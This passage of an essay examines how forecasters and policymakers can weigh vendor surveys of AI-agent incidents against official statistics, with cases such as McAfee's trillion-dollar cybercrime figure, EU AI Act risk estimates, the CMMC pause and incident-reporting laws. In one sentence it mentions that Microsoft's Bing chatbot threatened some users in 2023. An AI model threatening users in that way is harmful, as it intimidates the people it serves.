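A forecaster who publishes only the 46% hides most of the uncertainty. Readers should also be told that the surveys are compatible with agent incidents at one organisation in ten or at a majority of organisations.

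A small random sample would be worth more than any number of these surveys. If 200 randomly chosen organisations all answered accurately and 46% reported an incident, the 95% confidence interval would be 39% to 53%. A weighted average of that sample and the three vendor surveys would give the surveys about 1% of the weight in total. In practice many of the 200 would refuse, but a survey team would still learn more by spending its budget on persuading them than on recruiting another thousand volunteers.

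#### Updating an earlier estimate

Suppose a forecaster's other evidence pointed to an incident rate of about 20%, with a 95% range of 5% to 54%. On the log-odds scale, that estimate has a mean of −1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Weighting each source by 1 divided by its variance gives the other evidence 68% of the weight and the corrected surveys 32%. The combined estimate is 27%, with a 95% range of 9% to 57%.

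The estimate would have risen from 20% to 50% if the forecaster had taken the surveys' 70% without correcting for bias. With the correction, the change is modest, which seems right for evidence of this quality.

Giving the surveys zero weight requires believing that their bias could be extremely large. If the standard deviation of the bias were 3.0 instead of 1.0, the surveys would get only 6% of the weight. They could then plausibly multiply or divide the true odds by more than 300, even after the correction. An error that large may be believable for ransomware, where one insurer's odds were 37 times the official ones, but it is hard to believe for a broad question about incidents.

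### When a trend is safer than a level

Vendor surveys are most useful for tracking trends, but only if their bias stays about the same, so that it cancels out when a reader compares two years.

How much the same can be worked out. Let σ be the standard deviation of the bias in each year, and let r be the correlation between one year's bias and the next. The bias then adds an error to the measured change with a standard deviation of

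σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

If σ is 1.0 and r is 0.9, the uncertainty in the trend is 0.45, less than half the uncertainty in the level. If r is 0.5, the uncertainty in the trend is 1.0, so the trend is no more reliable than the level, and at lower correlations it is less reliable. r could easily fall below 0.5 for a vendor that changes its panel, countries and questions every year.

Small changes are hard to detect even in a fairly stable series. The official British rate fell from 50% in the 2023/2024 survey to 43% a year later, a drop of 0.28 on the log-odds scale, and then held steady. In a vendor survey with a correlation of 0.9, shifts in the bias alone could easily produce a change that large.

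DSIT can make the comparison because it keeps its methods stable. It selects businesses at random every year, interviews most of them by telephone and publishes a list of changes to the questionnaire. In the latest survey it altered the weighting, but only to correct for interviewing extra businesses in some regions. When a change is too large, it tells readers not to compare the results. A reader who ignored Klahr and colleagues' warning about the 2017 survey would have thought that breaches nearly doubled in a year. The US Census Bureau's figure for AI use made a similar jump when the Bureau changed its question.

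Trends in vendor surveys can be harder to interpret. For example, neither the rise nor the later fall in Hiscox's attack figures is good evidence about Britain. Hiscox (2024) announced that the share of companies facing attacks had risen for the fourth year running, to 67%, around the time the official British rate was falling. A year later its figure was 59%, but the later survey covered a different set of countries and only firms with fewer than 250 employees.

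Asking firms whether attacks have increased is also different from measuring the change. Insurance Times reports that 70% of the 250 British respondents to Hiscox's 2024 survey had seen attacks increase over the past year. Their answers are compatible with the official fall. If criminals send twice as many fraudulent emails to firms they already target, most victims will see an increase even though no new firm becomes a victim.

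A survey's trend is also more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size. Suppose the true incident rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a survey has a constant bias of 1.0 in log-odds. The survey will show a rise from 13% to 23%, which is the right direction but twice the true increase in percentage points. Forecasters using a vendor's trend should therefore apply the change in odds to the benchmark rather than add the vendor's percentage points to it.

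### Checking old forecasts

Vendors also publish expectations, which are easy to check later. McKinsey has checked some of its own. In its 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 14% said in 2026 that this had happened.

| Effect of AI on the organisation's workforce | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
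|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Respondents overestimated both increases and decreases. A change in who responded doesn't explain this, because the pattern was the same among those who answered in both years. Timing might explain a little of it, because the 2025 survey closed at the end of July and the 2026 survey opened in early May, so the organisations had only nine to eleven months to make the expected cuts.

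The respondents, not McKinsey, made these forecasts about their own organisations. McKinsey also deserves credit for listing the missed forecasts among its main findings, since a firm that sells advice on AI might prefer readers to believe that AI is changing companies quickly.

If respondents overestimate cuts by as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, about 17% will report a reduction, compared with the 39% who expect one. One year's error is thin evidence for this correction. Among large organisations, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same year, so actual cuts could move closer to expectations. A sensible forecast would be centred somewhat above 17%, with a wide range.

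Expectations about security budgets were more accurate in the old British survey. In 2014, 51% of large organisations expected to spend more on security in the coming year, and PwC found a year later that 44% had. Among small organisations, 42% expected to spend more and 44% did. The respondents weren't the same people, so the close match could be partly luck. But managers largely control next year's budget, whereas cutting jobs because of AI also depends on how well the technology works.

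Forecasters can score the dated predictions of research firms such as Gartner in the same way. They should record every prediction when it appears, along with its deadline and the source they will use to check it, because people tend to remember the predictions that came true. They can score a prediction about a percentage by its distance from the outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A firm that gave ten events a 90% chance each and saw six of them happen would score 0.33, while someone who had said 50% every time would score 0.25.

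## How policymakers can use these sources

A forecaster tries to estimate a probability as accurately as possible, but a policymaker has to decide whether to act on it, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a 30% chance of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella but not to cancel a wedding.

### When weak evidence is enough

In the simplest case, acting is worthwhile if

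probability that the problem is serious > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent if the problem is serious

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that AI agents are doing serious harm at ordinary companies. A vendor then publishes an alarming survey, and the officials judge that such a result was twice as likely if the problem is serious as if it isn't. The odds go from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, so the probability rises to 18%. The government is considering two measures, with these invented costs and benefits:

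| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the problem is serious | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data on AI incidents through an official survey | $10 million | $80 million | 12.5% |
| Make every company that uses agents pay for a yearly audit | $500 million | $750 million | 67% |

The vendor's survey is enough to justify collecting data, which wasn't worthwhile when the probability was 10%, but it falls far short of justifying the audits. To get from 10% to 67%, the officials would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18. Five surveys like the first, each doubling the odds, would multiply them by 32 if the surveys' errors were unrelated. A single good official survey could also provide strong enough evidence.

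The $80 million figure is based on the assumption that the government would act on what it learned. If ministers would reject the audits whatever the data showed, collecting the data would prevent no harm.

Waiting for data also allows harm to occur. Suppose the official survey takes a year, and a quarter of the $750 million in harm would occur in that year. At a probability of 18%, the expected harm from waiting is about $34 million. Ordering the audits immediately has an 82% chance of wasting $500 million, an expected loss of about $409 million, so it is better to wait. But if the audits could prevent $7.5 billion of harm, the minimum probability needed to justify them would fall below 7%, and they would have been worthwhile even before the vendor published anything.

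### The dispute over evidence standards

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule that produces information.

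Casper and colleagues base their case on the claim that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than others, and technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers. Lawyers also warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents can turn up in court. A shortage of evidence may therefore reflect these incentives as much as a shortage of harm. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

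One objection is that process rules can also be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that these rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to meet the most demanding of the paper's 15 goals. This answers the objection well for large AI developers, but less well for small companies that only use AI, because they have made no such promises and have fewer staff to keep the records.

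Casper and colleagues were responding in part to a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued that "highly committal" policy should wait until the risks meet a high standard of evidence. They found the essay's milestones too vague to guide anyone. They also pointed out that the essay didn't disclose five authors' ties to AI companies.

Bommasani and 19 colleagues developed the position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They ask how evidence should inform policy, what evidence exists and how policy can help produce more of it faster. Their proposals include testing models before release, requiring developers to disclose more and monitoring harm afterwards. The two groups therefore now agree on much of what governments should do first. They differ mainly on whether governments should hold off on regulating while the evidence is weak, and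 on how much to worry that a demand for evidence will become an excuse for delay.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes AI systems as rapidly becoming more capable while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge, in a passage quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026). The report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". *The AI evidence dilemma*, in the newsletter One Giant Leap, says that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little carries its own risks. The report is about the most capable general-purpose systems, and the dilemma is milder for AI deployment risk because many of the harms are common enough to count.

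Casper and colleagues' position implies that an alarming vendor survey can be enough reason to make companies keep records or report incidents, and that a lack of such surveys should not reassure policymakers. But they worry mainly about companies that play down risk, whereas security vendors gain by playing it up. Policymakers can therefore know that industry evidence is skewed without knowing which way to correct for it.

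On Bommasani and colleagues' view, a vendor survey shouldn't be the basis for a rule that is expensive or hard to reverse, and governments should use policy to replace it with better evidence. The evidence dilemma helps explain why officials use vendor figures anyway. A company can survey a few hundred people and publish within months, long before official statistics exist. That speed makes vendor surveys useful for deciding what to investigate.

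### The trillion-dollar estimate

In January 2009 the security software company McAfee announced that data theft and cybercrime had cost businesses worldwide more than $1 trillion the year before. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced the figure's origin for the news organisation ProPublica.

McAfee had hired a marketing company to survey about 1,000 executives. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write a report. The average company in the report had lost $4.6 million in intellectual property. The $1 trillion figure wasn't in the report. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff produced it for the press release by multiplying the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million each, it would take about 217,000 companies to reach $1 trillion.

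Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw the number in a draft of the release a few days before publication and raised concerns. McAfee denied that Purdue had ever told it the survey couldn't support the number. Eugene Spafford, another of the researchers, said he was "really kind of appalled" when the number appeared in the news.

Four months later the White House cited the press release in a review of cybersecurity policy, and President Obama used the $1 trillion figure in a speech. Melissa Hathaway, who had led the review, told ProPublica that she had been comfortable with the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue. She largely stopped using it after looking into the method, but others kept citing it. In July 2012 Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, repeated it while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law, and the main sponsors of a Senate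 bill had cited it too. According to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*, a later study that McAfee also paid for implied that the figure was roughly three times too high.

Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and attributed the figure to the security company Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan found that Symantec had taken the figure from elsewhere and cited a paper that didn't contain it. The correct reference led to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said the number wasn't its own and pointed to a Justice Department document, which cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a US Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

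An official could have discovered either problem by looking for the questionnaire and the calculation behind the number. The case for the Senate bill may not have required a number that large. The bill would have made it easier to share information about threats and set voluntary standards for critical infrastructure. If these measures cost $1 billion a year and prevented 1% of losses, they would pay for themselves once losses passed $100 billion, a tenth of McAfee's estimate. The officials would have made a stronger case by showing that the bill was worthwhile even on a low estimate.

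### How many AI systems are high-risk?

Industry figures also featured in the debate over the European Union's AI Act, this time as an argument for caution in regulating. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the cost of the law depends on how many systems count as high-risk. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

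Industry studies produced higher numbers. In 2022 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, and several national AI associations surveyed 113 start-ups, and 33% expected their systems to be high-risk. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified more than 100 systems under the draft law. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk but couldn't place the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could be from 18% to 58%.

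A third study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, came from a sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe. It looked at 628 German AI start-ups and could classify 559, of which 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. Bavaria's digital ministry funded the programme that carried out the study.

These studies measured different things than the Commission did. The 2022 survey recorded what founders expected, and founders who feared the law had more reason to answer. The 2023 study used a library of AI applications that came out of a project with a federal ministry, according to the institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). A library of examples doesn't show how often companies use each kind. Suppose 80% of AI systems in human resources are high-risk, compared with 10% of all others. The overall high-risk share would be 17% if a tenth of the library were about human resources, and 27.5%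 if a quarter were.

The start-up study classified only the riskiest use of each company's AI. If a typical start-up's product had four uses and each had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use. So the study's result is compatible with a share of high-risk systems near the bottom of the Commission's range.

A high figure suits an organisation that represents or advises AI developers, because it makes the law look more burdensome than the Commission had expected. The 2023 study contains suggestions for a more precise classification and an open appeal to negotiators to adopt them. But the institute published a database of 641 classified systems, so outsiders can check its judgements, which few vendor surveys allow.

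The most useful result was that appliedAI couldn't classify 40% of the applications in its sample. Even if the sample was unrepresentative, specialists' inability to classify dozens of ordinary applications is good evidence that the draft law was unclear. That justified writing better guidance, but not changing how many systems the law should cover. The law firm Arthur Cox reported in *EU AI Act* (2026) that the Commission has since produced draft guidelines on classification and that the EU has extended key deadlines by up to two years.

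### A maturity rating written into contracts

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is an example of a government making a maturity rating a condition of doing business. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Pentagon expected 35% of contractors to need an outside assessment at Level 2, the middle of three levels, and only 2% to qualify for a self-assessment at that level. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July 2026.

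There were far too few assessors to certify 35% of the Pentagon's contractors every three years. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record by a compliance software vendor, counted 103 authorised assessment firms and 1,074 Level 2 certificates at the end of March. If the Pentagon has 200,000 contractors, 35% is 70,000, and each firm would have to average more than four assessments a week.

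The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says contracts can require no more than self-assessments during the pause. Secureframe reports that contracting officers also had to remove requirements for outside assessments from open tenders, and from existing contracts when they were next modified. Morrison Foerster explains in *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026) that contractors won't need an outside assessment for Level 2, or a government one for Level 3, unless the department reinstates the requirement or creates a new one.

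Cost was the main argument for the pause, but the outside check accounts for only about $205,200, roughly a third, of the estimated $593,800 cost of certifying a small firm. A firm that assesses itself still spends about $388,600, according to a Small Business Administration estimate reported by Secureframe, and the government gets a score that may be badly inflated.

The extra third is worth paying only if it prevents enough harm. If a theft of a contractor's files does $5 million of damage, outside assessments pay for themselves by preventing one theft for every 24 companies certified. If the files describe a weapon and the damage is $100 million, preventing one theft for every 490 or so companies is enough. The Pentagon can't estimate how many thefts certification prevents until it compares ratings with what later happens to the companies.

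The department's reform task force requested comments under the title "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the Defense Industrial Base". Secureframe notes that five of its seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. The department received about 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause, SC Media reports. Much as in a vendor survey, the respondents selected themselves and the questions leaned one way. Policymakers can use the responses to find complaints to investigate, but not to estimate what share of contractors favour the pause or to judge whether it makes military data less safe.

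Once a rating exists, other buyers may rely on it too. Secureframe describes a Lockheed Martin policy under which suppliers that report Level 2 or higher, even from a self-assessment, skip a risk survey and get a "Green" rating by default. A supplier can therefore avoid closer inspection by rating itself Level 2 or higher.

Any government that wrote an AI maturity level into its contracts would face the same problems, and less research supports these levels. It could instead require a few specific safeguards, such as limits on which records an agent can open, and inspect a random sample of suppliers. It would then need fewer assessors and could drop a safeguard that turned out not to help.

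### What could replace vendor figures

Casper and colleagues include incident reporting among their 15 goals. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had enacted it. California and New York have since passed incident reporting laws.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose systems | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | 15 days |
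| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days for most incidents involving high-risk systems |

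Reports under the two state laws will cover rare and possibly catastrophic failures at a small number of AI developers, but not ordinary incidents at the companies that use AI. A bank whose AI agent repeatedly sends customer records to the wrong people has nothing to report under either law. A low count of reports in California or New York will therefore not be evidence against a vendor's figure for agent incidents.

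The EU's AI Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. But an office assistant that leaks a payroll file usually isn't a high-risk system, so the requirement wouldn't cover the leak. Key deadlines have also been extended, so it may be years before there are enough reports to show a trend.

A reporting duty doesn't guarantee complete reports, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to look closely at what went wrong. Casper and colleagues would add protection for whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers. Even complete reports would give only a count, and policymakers would also need a denominator, such as the number of companies using AI, to calculate a rate.

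Governments could also add a question to the incident forms that companies already fill in, asking whether an AI system contributed and how. Many companies must notify a regulator when they lose personal data, and American defence contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. The extra question would add little work. It would cover only incidents serious enough to trigger a report, but those matter most.

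Official business surveys are the best candidates for measuring the share of companies affected by AI incidents. The US Census Bureau already asks about AI use, and about 20,000 firms reply to each survey. If a quarter of them use AI, 5,000 firms could answer a question about incidents. If 10% of those had an incident in the past year, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point before allowing for weighting and nonresponse.

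The question would have to cover a whole year, because the Bureau's usual two-week period would catch few incidents. An incident rate of 10% a year is only about 0.4% in two weeks, or 20 of the 5,000 firms. In Britain, DSIT already asks businesses about AI and security breaches in the same survey, so it could add a question that connects the two.

The Bureau could also ask half of the firms about confirmed security incidents and the other half about confirmed or suspected incidents. With 2,500 AI-using firms in each half, it could measure how much the wording changes the answers, which none of the vendor surveys can do. Forecasters could use the results as a benchmark to correct the vendors' figures, and the vendors could adopt the better question.

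### What to require before citing a vendor figure

Official figures will take time, so policymakers will go on meeting vendor figures in briefings and consultation responses. The American Association for Public Opinion Research already expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions and how they found respondents. An official who wants to cite a vendor's figure should ask for these and a little more:

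- The sponsor, everyone who helped to write the questions or calculate the results, and any positions the researchers hold with the sponsor. With McAfee's estimate, the important fact was that its own staff, not Purdue's researchers, had calculated the total.
- The full questionnaire in its original order, including the questions that decided who could take part, any definitions and the ranges offered for amounts of money.
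- How the publisher recruited respondents, what it paid them and how it checked their jobs and employers.
- The response rate, with the number of people invited, turned away and counted in the results. If the sample came from an opt-in panel and nobody can calculate a meaningful rate, the publisher should admit that and leave out the margin of error.
- The distribution behind every average. For losses, this means the median, the share of the total that came from the largest few answers and what the analysts did with extreme ones. For incident rates, it means results by company size.
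- The unreleased results, or at least a list of the questions whose answers the sponsor has kept back.

How much missing information policymakers can accept depends on what they will use the figure for. An official deciding whether to add a question to a government survey can accept some gaps. An official preparing an impact assessment for an expensive mandate should leave the figure out if the sponsor won't provide the missing information. A minister who needs a number the same afternoon can still state who sponsored the survey, what the sponsor sells and how many people answered.
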